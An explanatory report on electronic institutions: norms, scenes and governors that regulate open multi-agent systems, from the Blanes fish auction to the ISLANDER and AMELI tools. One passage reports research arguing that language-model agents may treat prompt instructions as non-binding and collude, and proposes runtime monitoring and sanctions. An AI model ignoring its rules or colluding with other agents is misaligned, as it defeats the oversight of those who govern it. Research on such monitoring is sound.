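# Electronic institutions and norm-constrained agents: rules that make multi-agent systems cooperate

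## Why open systems of software agents need rules

An electronic institution is a machine-readable set of roles, permitted interactions and rules for software agents, together with the software that applies them. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1990s with online markets in mind, where programs with different owners trade. The buyer wants low prices, the seller wants high ones, and neither can see how the other's program works. They can still do business if both know which actions the market allows and something ensures that a winning bidder pays.

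An agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of its own goals. Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2004), in *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions*, also count people as agents if they persist, have an identity, can communicate and can take on commitments. Several agents acting in one environment make up a multi-agent system, and the system is open if agents of unknown design and interests may enter and leave it. In such a system, as d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues describe it in *Communicating Open Systems*, different people build the agents, in different languages and for different parties, and no component can access another's internal state. A designer who cannot look inside the agents cannot check their intentions or correct their code, and can govern only the communication between them.

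*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) makes the case for setting rules in advance, using the example of mobile robots. A project at Stanford planned to fill a new building with about a hundred of them, each programmed by a different member of the department. In principle, one programmer could write all the programs and plan for every possible encounter, but no single person controls all the robots, and adding a robot would mean reprogramming the rest. The robots could instead settle conflicts as they arise, by negotiating or appealing to a central controller. With enough robots, though, the controller would be overwhelmed by appeals, or the robots would have to negotiate at every step. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating. Shoham and Tennenholtz call such a rule a social law. Each programmer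 gives up plans that involve driving on the left, and in return can count on the other robots to follow the same rule.

The guarantee holds only if all the programmers obey. This is a mild assumption for a keep-right rule, since a robot gains nothing by driving on the left when all the others drive on the right. But Tennenholtz (1998) conceded that the theory had assumed obedience, and that some laws might be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer.

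### Norms and institutions

A norm is an explicit rule about what an agent in a given role must, may or must not do under given conditions. For example, a buyer who has won a box of fish must pay for it before taking it away. An institution is a whole body of such constraints. The term comes from economics, where the economic historian Douglass North defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction" (North, 1991, *Institutions*). He included taboos, customs and codes of conduct as well as constitutions, laws and property rights.

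The builders of electronic institutions adopted the formal half of the definition. Arcos and colleagues, who cite North for the idea of "artificial restrictions" on how agents interact, require the conventions to be explicit and admit only agents willing to conform to them. An electronic institution in their sense is therefore not open to every agent. But it does not rely on trust in a newcomer's willingness, because it guarantees that participants comply.

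North also described when people need such constraints. Self-interested people will usually find it worthwhile to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, know how the other side has behaved before, and are few in number. Cooperation is hard to sustain without these conditions, or when people can foresee their last deal. In a village, close personal ties keep trade honest with little effort. Long-distance trade needed standard weights and measures, notaries, consuls and merchant courts. An open system of agents looks much more like long-distance trade, because a newcomer has no record, an agent can leave after one bad deal, and the population may be large. Effective institutions, in North's account, make cooperating more rewarding or defecting less so.

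### A game with four agents

Suppose four agents share a fund. Each holds 1 unit and may either contribute it or keep it. The fund doubles the contributions and splits the total equally among all four agents, including any that contributed nothing. If *k* agents contribute, each of the four receives 2*k*/4 = *k*/2. A contributor therefore nets *k*/2 − 1, and an agent that kept its unit nets *k*/2.

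If all four contribute, each nets 1. If three contribute and one does not, the free-rider gets 1.5 and each contributor gets 0.5. From the point of view of a single agent the choice looks like this:

| Other agents contributing | Net gain from contributing | Net gain from keeping the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

Keeping the unit is better by 0.5 in every row. A contributed unit turns into 2, but the agent that contributed it gets back only a quarter of that, 0.5, and the other three get the remaining 1.5. So each agent does best to keep its unit whatever the others do, but if all four keep theirs, each nets 0 instead of the 1 it would net if all four contributed.

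This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, although all would be better off if all cooperated. Economists call this version a public goods game. Cooperation can fail even if no agent is malicious or badly programmed. Better information does not help, because an agent that knows exactly what the others will do still does best to keep its unit. In the example of the robots on the path, by contrast, a robot that knows the others keep right does best to keep right too.

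The dilemma arises only when the fund's multiplier is between one and four. If it were above four, each agent would get back more than it paid in and would contribute out of self-interest. If it were below one, contributing would destroy value and nobody should do it.

### Three ways to change the result

One remedy is regimentation, which means making a forbidden action impossible. The software that runs the fund could deduct a unit from every agent on entry, so that no agent could defect and each would net 1.

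Another approach is enforcement, which leaves the forbidden action possible but detects and penalizes it. Suppose the fund imposes a fine of 0.6 on every agent that keeps its unit. The lone free-rider now ends up with 0.9 instead of 1.5, which is less than the 1 it would have had by contributing. Any fine above 0.5 makes free-riding worse for an agent than contributing, whatever the other agents do, provided that no free-rider escapes detection. The calculation also leaves out the cost of monitoring.

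Alternatively, the designer can impose nothing and rely on conduct that spreads because it benefits the agents that adopt it. If the four agents play the game repeatedly and each contributes only as long as all the others do, an agent that keeps its unit gains 0.5 once and then forgoes 1 in every later round. This reciprocity needs no rule-maker, but it depends on the conditions North listed: repeated play, knowledge of what the others did, and a small number of players.

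Regimentation can prevent only violations that the software controls. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with "regulation", where agents can break a rule but choose not to, and credits the distinction to Jones and Sergot. It gives the example of a bank. The bank's software can ensure that an account is never overdrawn, but it cannot stop the customer from writing a check for more than the account holds, just as an online marketplace cannot stop a seller from failing to ship the goods. *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre) treats the choice between regimentation and enforcement as part of the wider problem of ensuring that agents comply with the norms a designer has specified.

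Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that agents should sometimes be able to break a norm, even where the software could make that impossible, because no set of constraints can cover every situation outside small controlled environments. Their example is a driverless taxi that exceeds the speed limit with a passenger in a medical emergency. If the car were unable to speed, the passenger might die. They add that agents that disobey for a reason can alert the institution to a norm that needs changing, and that a regimented system loses this information.

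### From the fish market to language models

Social laws came before electronic institutions. *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1992) was a preliminary report. The full paper followed three years later and credits Moses and Tennenholtz with making the idea explicit. Electronic institutions have a separate origin in the fish market of Blanes, on the Catalan coast.

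In the traditional auction there, buyers deal with an auction house rather than directly with the fishermen. The house displays the catch in labelled boxes, and for each box an auctioneer calls out a high price and then rapidly lower ones until a buyer says "mine". The house collects the money, takes a commission and pays the fishermen. It also checks that buyers have enough credit before letting them bid, so the winner can always pay.

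In *Agent Mediated Auctions*, Noriega (1997) turned this market into software. The project began as a toy problem for testing trading agents and grew into an argument that the public would trust electronic markets only if the market itself, like the auction house, was accountable for the soundness of the transactions. The thesis proposed "agent-mediated institutions", which restrict what agents of any design may do, and "governors", which enforce those restrictions. Noriega took up the economics during the project, and the acknowledgements thank a friend for suggesting North's work when Noriega was "re-inventing the wheel".

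When the auction moved into software, it needed a tie-breaking rule, as Noriega recounts in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*. Two buyers in a hall seldom shout at the same instant, but two programs with similar strategies may repeatedly make the same bid and deadlock the sale. A later system, MASFIT, let remote buyers send software agents to bid in several real fish auctions at once, alongside the people in the hall. Meanwhile, Noriega and others at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona generalised the auction house to any activity that agents repeat under fixed conventions. They described each institution by its roles and its scenes, or regulated activities, and built tools to go with the theory, including AMELI, the platform that runs an institution and enforces its conventions.

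Agents built on large language models have revived interest in the subject, partly because their developers tend to state rules in ordinary language in a prompt. Older systems used formal logic, and *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) traces the shift. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that capable models may treat such instructions as non-binding, and that agents that behave well individually can still collude once they interact. They therefore propose an institution that monitors and sanctions agents as they run. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) do not count a population of AI agents as a society unless it has shared rules.

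### Keeping the rules and doing well

Whether agents follow the rules is a separate question from whether following them produces a good collective outcome. The two are easy to confuse, since a rule usually exists because someone expects it to do good.

A rule can still work badly when every agent obeys it. The simplest traffic law in Shoham and Tennenholtz's paper is for robots that move on a square grid and cannot sense one another. It requires every robot to keep moving along a single route that passes through every square and returns to its start. If all of them obey, no two ever collide, and each robot reaches every target it is given. But on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a robot whose target is the square just behind it has to make 9,999 moves to get there. The paper also gives a more elaborate law for robots that can detect others one square away, which prevents collisions and lets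 the robots plan paths close to the best ones.

The same gap can occur in the four-agent game. A norm might require two agents to contribute in each round while the other two do not, with the agents taking turns. Contributors net 0 and the others net 1, so each agent averages 0.5 a round, half of what it would get if everyone contributed. A monitor would find no violations. The designer might also have misjudged the fund, so that it multiplies contributions by 0.8 instead of 2. If a norm requiring everyone to contribute is then perfectly enforced, each agent loses 0.2 a round, and an agent that broke the norm would increase the group's total payoff.

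Rules can also be bad without anyone having made a mistake. *Economic Performance Through Time* (North, 1994) argued that institutions are not usually created to be socially efficient, and that the formal rules, at least, serve the interests of those with the bargaining power to make them. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) similarly argues that an institution for artificial agents may be coherent on paper and within the agents' capacities, yet still perform poorly with a particular population of agents.

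Cooperation that benefits the agents can harm others. Two firms that keep their prices high, for example, are in a social dilemma, because either would gain by undercutting the other, but both do better if neither does. If they cooperate, their customers pay higher prices, so an institution meant to protect customers should try to break up the cooperation. The four agents around the fund do not raise this problem, because their cooperation harms nobody outside the game.

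## Writing an institution down: roles, scenes and norms

Software can apply an institution's rules only if someone has written them in a form it can read. The notation developed by the Barcelona group consists of a shared language, a set of scenes, a network connecting the scenes, and a set of norms. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) and *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues) both explain it using a double auction market, in which buyers and sellers name prices and the market then matches them. Traders first register which goods they want to buy or sell. When enough of them are interested in the same commodity, an agent called the trade manager opens an auction for it.

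### The shared language and the roles

Agents built by different people may not use the same words for the same things, so the institution has to supply a vocabulary and a grammar. Arcos and colleagues, in *Engineering Open Environments*, call this the dialogical framework and define it as a list of six items:

`DF = ⟨O, L, I, R_I, R_E, R_S⟩`

*O* is the ontology, the vocabulary for everything a message or norm may mention. *L* is the language in which agents write message content. *I* is a set of "illocutionary particles", words such as "request" or "promise" that mark the kind of act a message performs. The last three items are the internal roles, the external roles and the relationships between roles.

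An illocution is a message that counts as an action, such as a bid. It consists of a particle, a speaker, a hearer, content and a time. The idea comes from speech-act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats saying certain things, such as "I promise", as a way of doing them. FIPA ACL, a standard language for messages between agents, is also based on this theory. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) argues that agents built on language models also need standard protocols to interact reliably.

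The double auction market uses three particles, "inform", "failure" and "request", and four roles. Trade manager is an internal role, which only the institution's own staff agents can play. Trader, buyer and seller are external roles, open to agents from outside. The designer also specifies that no agent can be both a trade manager and a trader, and that any agent permitted to act as a trader may also act as a buyer or a seller. All the later rules refer to roles, so the designer can write them without knowing which agents will join.

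### A scene as a graph

The notation represents each scene, or regulated activity, as a graph. The nodes are states of the conversation, and the arcs are transitions between them. Each arc carries either a timeout or an illocution scheme, which is a message with blanks in it. A scheme may have constraints on how agents fill the blanks. An agent can send only messages that fit an arc leading out of the current state.

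Esteva and colleagues define a scene as a tuple, or ordered list, of eleven parts:

`s = ⟨R, CL, W, w0, Wf, (WA_r), (WE_r), Θ, λ, min, Max⟩`

The right-hand column below fills in each part for the trade room, the scene in which the auction takes place.

| Part | Meaning | In the trade room |
|---|---|---|
| R | Roles that take part | Trade manager, buyer, seller |
| CL | Language of the messages | The market's dialogical framework |
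| W | States | w0, w1, w2, w3 |
| w0 | Initial state | w0 |
| Wf | Final states | w2 |
| WA_r | States in which role *r* may enter | Buyers and sellers: w0, w1. Manager: w0 |
| WE_r | States in which role *r* may leave | Buyers and sellers: w0, w2. Manager: w2 |
| Θ | Arcs between states | w0→w1, w1→w1, w0→w3, w1→w3, w3→w2 |
| λ | Label on each arc | A bid or offer, a timeout, or the announcement of contracts |
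| min, Max | Fewest and most agents in each role | Exactly one manager, any number of buyers and sellers |

The auction begins in state w0. The first bid or offer moves it to w1, where it stays as more arrive. When the timeout expires, the scene moves to w3, and the manager matches buyers with sellers. The manager then announces the resulting contracts, which moves the scene to w2 and ends it. A second timeout leads straight from w0 to w3, so a room where nobody bids does not stay open forever.

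The graph restricts the agents' movements as well as their messages. In w1, buyers and sellers can enter but not leave, so once anyone has made a bid or an offer, nobody can leave until the manager has announced the contracts.

This is the label for a seller's offer:

`inform(?s:seller, ?t:tradeMgr, offer(?offer))`

The question marks are the blanks. When a seller sends a matching message, its name, the manager's name and the offer fill them, and the scene keeps these values. A later label can refer back to a stored value with an exclamation mark. d'Inverno and colleagues use this to write a constraint for an ascending auction, `?bid ≥ !highestbid + 5EUR`, under which a new bid must beat the highest so far by at least five euros. (Read strictly, the tuple allows only one label for each pair of states, whereas the trade room has two arcs from w0 to w1, one for buyers and one for sellers.)

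### Connecting the scenes

The performative structure is the network of scenes and the rules for which roles may move from one to another. The market has four scenes: an entrance called the root, a meeting room where the manager brings traders together, a trade room, and an exit. Only one meeting room exists at a time, but the market can run many trade rooms at once, each a separate "execution" of the same scene.

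Agents move between scenes through a transition, which is a kind of waiting area. At an "and" transition, agents wait for one another and then enter several scenes in parallel. At an "or" transition, each agent chooses where to go next. Esteva and colleagues let the agent choose "which target scenes to enter", in the plural, while the later formal model by d'Inverno and colleagues allows it only one.

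Each arc into a transition or out of it has a label listing the roles that may use it. An arc from a transition to a scene also has a type, because that scene may already have several executions:

- *new* creates a fresh execution for the agent to join;
- *one* lets the agent join a single existing execution;
- *some* lets it join several of them;
- *all* puts it into every one.

A *new* arc would suit a trade manager opening an auction for cod, and a *one* arc a trader who wants to join it. That trader enters the market and the meeting room as a trader, then becomes a buyer or a seller on the way to the trade room, which has no arcs for traders. An agent that arrives as a buyer can send bids but not offers to sell.

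MASFIT, the system that connected software buyers to real fish auctions, needed a larger network of scenes. Arcos and colleagues describe one scene for admission to the federation of auction houses and another where buyers can look up past data. Each auction house has its own scenes for admission, registration of the fish, bidding and results. An agent admitted to the federation may still have permission to bid in one port but not in another. Each buyer agent also has a private scene at each auction house that admits it, where it programs a simpler agent to bid for it.

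### What an agent owes later

Scenes and transitions determine what an agent can do next. Norms deal with what it must do later, often in a different scene. Esteva and colleagues write them in this form:

`done(s1, γ1) ∧ … ∧ done(sm, γm) ∧ e1 ∧ … ∧ ek ∧ ¬done(sm+1, γm+1) ∧ … ∧ ¬done(sm+n, γm+n) → obl1 ∧ … ∧ oblp`

Here `done(s, γ)` means that some agent has sent a message matching the scheme γ in scene *s*. The *e* terms are conditions on the values in those messages, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". If agents have sent the first group of messages, the conditions hold, and nobody has sent the second group, the obligations on the right are in force. Each obligation names an agent, a message and the scene in which the agent must send it.

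Esteva and colleagues' own example of a norm is that a buyer who accepts an offer must pay for it. The trade room described above has no message for accepting an offer, since the manager simply announces the contracts, and the market has no scene for payment. Suppose the designer adds both. The norm is then:

```
done(tradeRoom, inform(b:buyer, t:tradeMgr, accept(o, p)))
∧ p > 0
∧ ¬done(payment, inform(b:buyer, t:tradeMgr, pay(o, p)))
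→ obl(b, inform(b:buyer, t:tradeMgr, pay(o, p)), payment)
```

A letter has the same value wherever it appears. If a buyer accepts offer 7 at €18, the first two lines are true. The third is also true until the buyer pays, so the buyer must send a message in the payment scene stating that it pays €18 for offer 7. When it sends that message, the third line becomes false and the obligation ends.

The scene graph regiments bidding, so a buyer cannot send a bid in a state that has no arc for one. The payment norm still allows the buyer to default, and its formula does not specify the consequences, which are left to sanctions.

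*Verifying Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2004) adds prohibitions, called integrity norms. These have the same kind of left-hand side, but their right-hand side is the symbol ⊥, which means a violation has occurred. Every message carries a time, and norms can compare times as numbers, so a designer can also set a deadline, such as payment within an hour of acceptance.

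### The ISLANDER editor and its checks

Designers write these specifications in ISLANDER, a graphical editor. They draw the relationships between roles, the scene graphs and the performative structure, and enter the rest as text in forms. ISLANDER exports the result in XML, a structured text format, and AMELI can load and run the file without further programming. Pierucci and colleagues list both programs among the foundations of their 2026 proposal for governing AI agents.

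ISLANDER also has a textual language. Huget, Esteva and colleagues (2002), in *Model Checking Electronic Institutions*, print a complete scene in it, the one where buyers apply to join the Blanes fish auction. One of its arcs reads:

`(W1 W3 (deny (!y buyer-admitter) (!x buyer) (deny (?deny-code))))`

In state W1, the admitter that received a buyer's request can refuse that buyer, giving a code for the reason. A refusal moves the scene to W3, where the buyer can try again.

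The editor can find several kinds of mistake before any agent enters. Arcos and colleagues list four checks:

- Every element that the specification refers to must exist.
- Agents must be able to reach each scene in every role it admits, and to get from any scene to the exit without becoming stuck.
- Within a scene, every state must be reachable from the initial one and must have a path to a final one, and the labels must use the shared language correctly.
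- For each norm, the agents concerned must be able to reach the scene where they have to fulfil it.

Huget and colleagues tested scenes with SPIN, a program that searches the possible runs of a system for one that breaks a stated claim. Their tool translates a scene into a form SPIN accepts and, for every state, adds the claim that an agent that reaches it can never leave the scene properly. A run that breaks this claim shows a way out from that state, so the designer wants every claim to fail.

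A way out may still depend on another agent. In the admission scene, a buyer that has sent its request waits in W1, and both arcs from W1 need a message from the admitter. The scene passes the test because the admitter can answer, but there is no timeout, so the buyer is stuck if the admitter never does. The admitter is a staff agent, so the designer can at least inspect its code.

ISLANDER's checks are also incomplete. d'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that the editor tests only some of their conditions for a well-formed institution, because a programmer must build in each test separately. One condition is that any role that can enter a scene must later be able to leave it. They illustrate this with a faulty auction scene, in which the designer gave buyers an exit state but forgot to give the auctioneer one, and they check it by hand.

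All these checks concern the structure of the rules, so a market can pass every one and still produce few trades or bad prices. Designers can study these outcomes by running the specification in a simulator called SIMDEI with different populations of buyers and sellers.

### Norms that no one can obey together

Norms that are harmless individually may conflict when combined. In their paper on consistency, Esteva and colleagues call an institution norm-consistent if it has at least one complete run in which no agent breaks a prohibition and every obligation is fulfilled by the end.

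A small institution that fails this test needs only two scenes. In the first, called "deal", a seller makes an offer and the buyer accepts it, and the graph has no other path. In the second, called "settlement", the buyer can pay and the seller can deliver, in either order, and a clerk can close the scene at any point. The designer has consulted both sides and adopted a rule from each, so that there are four norms (in shortened notation, with *t1* as the time of payment and *t2* as the time of delivery):

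```
N1  uttered(deal, accept) → uttered(settlement, pay)
N2  uttered(deal, accept) → uttered(settlement, deliver)
N3  uttered(settlement, pay) ∧ uttered(settlement, deliver) ∧ t1 ≤ t2 → ⊥
N4  uttered(settlement, pay) ∧ uttered(settlement, deliver) ∧ t2 ≤ t1 → ⊥
```

N3 protects buyers from paying before they have the goods, and N4 protects sellers from delivering before they have the money. No run complies with all four norms, because every run includes an acceptance, which obliges the buyer to pay and the seller to deliver. If either fails to act, N1 or N2 remains unfulfilled. If both act, whoever acts first breaks N3 or N4, and if they act at the same instant, they break both.

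ISLANDER's check on norms, as Arcos and colleagues describe it, would not catch this conflict, because both agents can reach the settlement scene and each obligation can be met on its own. It appears only when a program checks whole runs against all four norms together.

The definition of consistency is weak, however, because it requires only one compliant run. Suppose the designer adds an arc to the first scene that lets the buyer refuse the offer. A run that ends in a refusal triggers none of the norms, so the institution counts as consistent even though no sale can go through without a violation. Runs of the double auction market can avoid the norms in a similar way, since nobody has to bid. A better test is whether every acceptance can lead to a compliant ending. Esteva and colleagues hoped to go further in this direction by finding and diagnosing partial runs that cannot reach a compliant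 ending.

Checking consistency can also take a lot of computation. In general, a program may search forever for a compliant run that does not exist. The check always finishes if every variable has a finite set of possible values, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially. With ten variables and twenty possible values for each, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, combinations. Standard constraint-solving techniques can reduce the search.

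Another notation, InstAL, comes with a tool that helps detect and repair such conflicts. According to *Governing Governance* (2017), InstAL uses a sequence of observed events to compute which obligations and permissions hold at each step, and a companion program searches for rule changes that would remove an inconsistency.

### What the notation cannot express well

Agents in this notation can act only by sending messages. d'Inverno and colleagues defend the restriction with the example of correspondence chess, where players post their moves to each other and don't need to share a board. This works because a chess move is whatever the players agree to record as one, but delivering fish requires actually shipping them. In the institution above, "deliver" is a message from the seller, so the software counts N2 as fulfilled once the seller sends it, even if nothing has been shipped. d'Inverno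 and colleagues accept that someone must tie the institution's terms to things in the world, for example by linking the auctioneer's declaration of a sale to a bank transfer.

Researchers who work with robots write norms about acts instead. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) gives the norm `must((Buyer, Pays, Cash))`, which combines a role, an action and an object. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) uses a separate "grounding" to connect such abstract terms to a particular setting, so that the same rules of football can apply to children or to robots. Separating the two makes the norm easier to state, but the designer still has to specify what counts as paying in each setting.

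The institution's rules also don't cover what happens outside it. If two buyers agree by telephone not to bid against each other, every message they send in the trade room may still be valid.

Vague standards are also hard to write as norms. The conditions in a norm can compare numbers and test whether something belongs to a set, but "bargain in good faith" doesn't fit either form. A designer could replace it with measurable rules: answer every offer within a minute, make at least three counteroffers, and never withdraw a concession. An agent with no intention of reaching a deal could obey all of these by conceding one cent at a time. Alternatively, a staff agent could judge each case and announce a finding of bad faith, which a norm could then use as a condition. The specification would record that finding but not the standard used to reach it.

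Designers of language-model agents can write "bargain in good faith" into a prompt, but a tool like ISLANDER cannot check in advance whether that instruction conflicts with the others unless someone formalizes it.

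## Running an institution: how AMELI checks every message

The Barcelona group wrote AMELI, the platform that runs ISLANDER's files, after building several versions of the electronic fish market, each with its own supporting software. In *Infrastructures to Engineer Open Agent Environments by Means of Electronic Institutions*, de Jonge, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2015) recall that those versions took a lot of effort to build because the programmers had to work out low-level communication each time. With AMELI, a designer can change a rule just by loading a new file.

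### The four components

AMELI stands between the participating agents and the network that carries their messages. It is itself a multi-agent system, with four kinds of component:

| Component | Number running | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Institution manager | One per institution | Starts the institution, admits agents, opens new scenes |
| Transition manager | One per transition | Routes agents from one scene to the next |
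| Scene manager | One per running scene | Checks messages, records the state of the scene, runs timeouts |
| Governor | One per participating agent | Carries all of the agent's messages and tracks its obligations |

Outside agents can communicate only with their own governors, not with scene managers or directly with each other. Esteva and colleagues therefore divide AMELI into a public layer, which contains the governors, and a private layer, which contains everything else. To connect, an agent only has to open a channel to its governor, through a network socket or Java events, and use the governor's message format. Otherwise, it can have any design.

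Between them, the components maintain a record of the institution's current state:

`Ω = ⟨Ag, Σ, T, Obl⟩`

*Ag* is the set of participating agents, Σ the running scenes, *T* the transitions with any agents waiting in them, and *Obl* the obligations that agents have yet to fulfil. Each running scene has its own record of the state it has reached in its graph, the agents present and their roles, and the values from earlier messages, such as the price of each offer.

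### How AMELI rejected a bid

Esteva and colleagues show a run of the double auction market in which a buyer called BIGWire asked for 0 units at €18. A message like this takes the following route:

1. The buyer sends its governor a request to speak in the trade room. The request identifies the conversation, the kind of action and the content of the message.
2. The governor replies "agree", "refuse" or "unknown". At this stage "agree" means only that the request is well formed.
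3. The governor forwards the message to the scene manager of that trade room.
4. The scene manager compares the message with the labels on the arcs leading out of the current state, and tests any constraints on those arcs. BIGWire's demand broke a constraint, evidently one on the quantity.
5. The scene manager leaves the state of the scene as it was, and the governor tells the buyer that the action has failed and why.

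If BIGWire had asked for 5 units, the scene manager would have moved the scene along the matching arc, stored the quantity and price, and sent the demand to the trade manager's governor. That governor would have passed it on to the trade manager, and BIGWire's governor would have reported success. The trade manager never receives the demand for 0 units, so its programmer does not have to write code for that case.

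Scene managers also run the timeouts. If a timeout expires before a valid message arrives, the manager moves the scene along the corresponding arc and informs all the governors.

Agents go through a similar check when they request to move between scenes. The governor first confirms that the performative structure has an arc for the agent's role. The scene manager waits until the scene reaches a state in which that role may leave, halts the scene, and lets the agent leave unless too few agents would remain. A transition manager then handles the move, and if the agent has requested a new trade room, it sends a request to the institution manager to start one. In the published run, one trade room had finished after a session with a trade manager, two buyers and two sellers, and another held only a trade manager waiting for traders.

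By 2010 the group was describing a different division of labor. In *Dispatching Agents in Electronic Institutions*, by Ceballos, Noriega and Cantu, each governor keeps its own copy of the institution's state and passes on only messages that satisfy the rules. Scene managers then don't have to deal with faulty messages, but the copies have to agree. If two buyers claim the same box of fish at the same instant, each governor may find its own buyer's message valid, so some component must still decide which came first.

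### An obligation from acceptance to payment

Governors keep track of what agents owe. Each one uses JESS, a rule engine, which is a program that stores facts and applies if-then rules to them. The facts are the messages that the governor's agent has sent and received. From each norm the governor makes one rule that creates an obligation and another that removes it. The payment norm from the previous section splits like this (in shortened notation):

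```
Activation:  done(tradeRoom, accept(o, p)) ∧ p > 0
             → add the obligation to say pay(o, p) in payment
               add the fulfilment rule, with o and p filled in

Fulfilment:  done(payment, pay(o, p))
             → remove the obligation
               remove this rule
```

Suppose the buyer accepts offer 7 at €18. The governor records the acceptance as a fact, and the activation rule fires. This rule puts a new obligation on the buyer's list and adds a fulfilment rule for this debt, with 7 and 18 in place of *o* and *p*. The governor tells the buyer about the obligation, and the buyer can ask to see its list at any time. When the buyer sends the message that it pays €18 for offer 7, the fulfilment rule deletes the obligation and then itself.

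If the buyer paid only €17, the message would not match the rule, so the obligation would remain. If the buyer had also accepted offer 9, the governor would hold a second fulfilment rule, and paying for one offer would not cancel the debt on the other.

Some norms need extra care because a governor has access only to its own agent's messages. Suppose a norm requires the seller to deliver once the buyer has paid. The buyer reports its payment to the trade manager, so the seller's governor does not receive that message and never creates the obligation. The designer would have to make the trade manager notify the seller of the payment. d'Inverno and colleagues mention a proposal to add a manager to each scene to activate norms there, plus one to coordinate them across the institution.

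### Obligations that an agent never meets

Esteva and colleagues do not explain what happens if the buyer never pays. They describe no deadline, alarm or penalty for an obligation, so it stays pending until it is fulfilled. The buyer can even leave the market in debt, because the only condition they give for leaving the institution is that the agent no longer takes part in any scene or transition.

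A designer can close part of this gap with the network of scenes. If the only way from the trade room to the exit is through the payment scene, and buyers can leave that scene only after paying, a buyer with a debt cannot leave in the normal way. It can still stay in the payment scene indefinitely, or its owner can switch it off. According to Ceballos and colleagues, the tools available in 2010 could not force an agent to act, move it to another scene or terminate it.

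MASFIT, the system for remote bidding in fish auctions, used contracts to deal with default because its software could not make buyers pay. *Fencing the Open Fields* (Noriega, 2006) explains that the auction house agreed to pay the seller for every item sold, whether or not the buyer paid. To protect itself, the auction house required each buyer to set up a credit line or some form of escrow when signing up.

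In the later formal model, d'Inverno and colleagues list fifteen operations that a platform for electronic institutions must support. None of them adds or removes an obligation, although the 2004 design had operations for both. d'Inverno and colleagues write that a designer who wants to handle commitments would need to add such operations, and that the model does not prescribe or prevent any particular method of enforcement.

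### What mediation guarantees

AMELI guarantees that the institution's state changes only when an agent sends a valid message, a timeout expires, or a manager authorizes a move. But a message is valid if the specification allows it, so the guarantee is only as good as the specification. If the designer had forgotten the constraint that BIGWire broke, the market would have accepted a demand for nothing.

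Agents can also do harm with messages that any sensible specification would allow. Suppose a fish auction with falling prices has two serious buyers, one willing to pay up to €20 a kilo and the other up to €18. If they compete, the first has to claim the box at around €18, before the second does. If they have agreed to take alternate boxes, the first can wait until the price reaches €10, and its bid is as valid as one at €18. The scene manager checks the bid against the auction rules and has no information about what the buyer would otherwise have paid.

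Noriega treats this disregard for motive as part of the design. In MASFIT, a buyer's agent decides what to put in its messages, and the market is not supposed to examine the agent's reasons. One attraction of the system was that a buyer could run several agents in different ports and coordinate them. Rival buyers' agents could coordinate in the same way, and each bid would look just as valid. To detect the collusion, someone would have to compare bids across many auctions or find outside evidence, such as a side payment between the buyers.

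AMELI does not guarantee that a scene will progress, because the scene may need an agent that is absent or busy. Ceballos and colleagues give the example of a university that audits the files of individual academics, where each file may need one of the institution's own agents. If those agents are all busy, the audit stops. Their solution is a "dispatcher", which receives requests for a missing role, invites suitable agents to join the scene and selects among those that accept. If there are not enough, it can start new ones, up to a limit. This works for the institution's own agents, whose code the operator controls, but it does not help if a scene is waiting for a particular buyer to pay.

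### Load and points of failure

Esteva and colleagues call AMELI scalable because it can run on several machines when it uses JADE, a common platform for multi-agent systems. They show the monitored run but give no measurements of speed or capacity. The 2012 evaluation by d'Inverno and colleagues doesn't include timings either.

The published design allows a rough count of messages. A bid that would take one delivery if agents wrote to each other directly takes four in AMELI: from the bidder to its governor, to the scene manager, to the addressee's governor, and to the addressee. The replies to the bidder add three more. Keeping the governors updated may add even more messages, since they and the scene manager maintain a shared view of the scene. If the manager sends every change to every governor in a room of 100 traders, each bid produces about 100 updates, and one bid from each trader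 produces about 10,000. Ten rooms with ten traders each would need only about 1,000 updates for the same number of bids. d'Inverno and colleagues say more generally that confining interactions to scenes, and running many copies of a scene at once, helps an institution grow.

The damage from a failure depends on which component fails. If a governor crashes, one agent loses its connection, perhaps just before a payment is due. If a scene manager crashes, one scene, such as an auction, stops. If the institution manager crashes, no agent can enter and no new scene can open. Esteva and colleagues describe no backup for any of these components.

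Noriega saw a similar weakness in Compranet, the Mexican federal government's online procurement system. It runs at a single site, and Noriega wrote that this centralization "concentrated risk of technical and political failure". Centralization also made the system easier to introduce, the rules easier to apply uniformly, and the authority behind the market visible to all its users.

### Trust in the operator

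Participants have to trust whoever runs AMELI. The operator's software receives every bid and decides whether it is valid, and outside agents cannot inspect the private layer. A dishonest operator could delay one buyer's messages by half a second in a fast auction, and the buyer would struggle to prove it.

In MASFIT, the virtual market owned the governors, and AUTEC, the firm that supplied the technology, owned part of that market. AUTEC also offered buyers ready-made bidding agents. Noriega observed that this blurred the line between the independent market-maker and the buyer, but that buyers would have struggled to develop such agents themselves. As a safeguard, AUTEC committed by contract to a certain level of service, with penalties if the system malfunctioned.

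Agents can also coordinate without a central operator. d'Inverno and colleagues discuss the Light Coordination Calculus, a language in which agents pass each other the rules of the interaction and a record of how far the conversation has got. Each agent reads the record, makes its move and sends everything on. This requires no governor, and the agents can agree on a protocol as they go. But they have to maintain the shared state themselves, which is harder when several conversations depend on one another. Each agent must also trust that the previous one has not altered the record, unless the system can check.

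### Later versions of the tools

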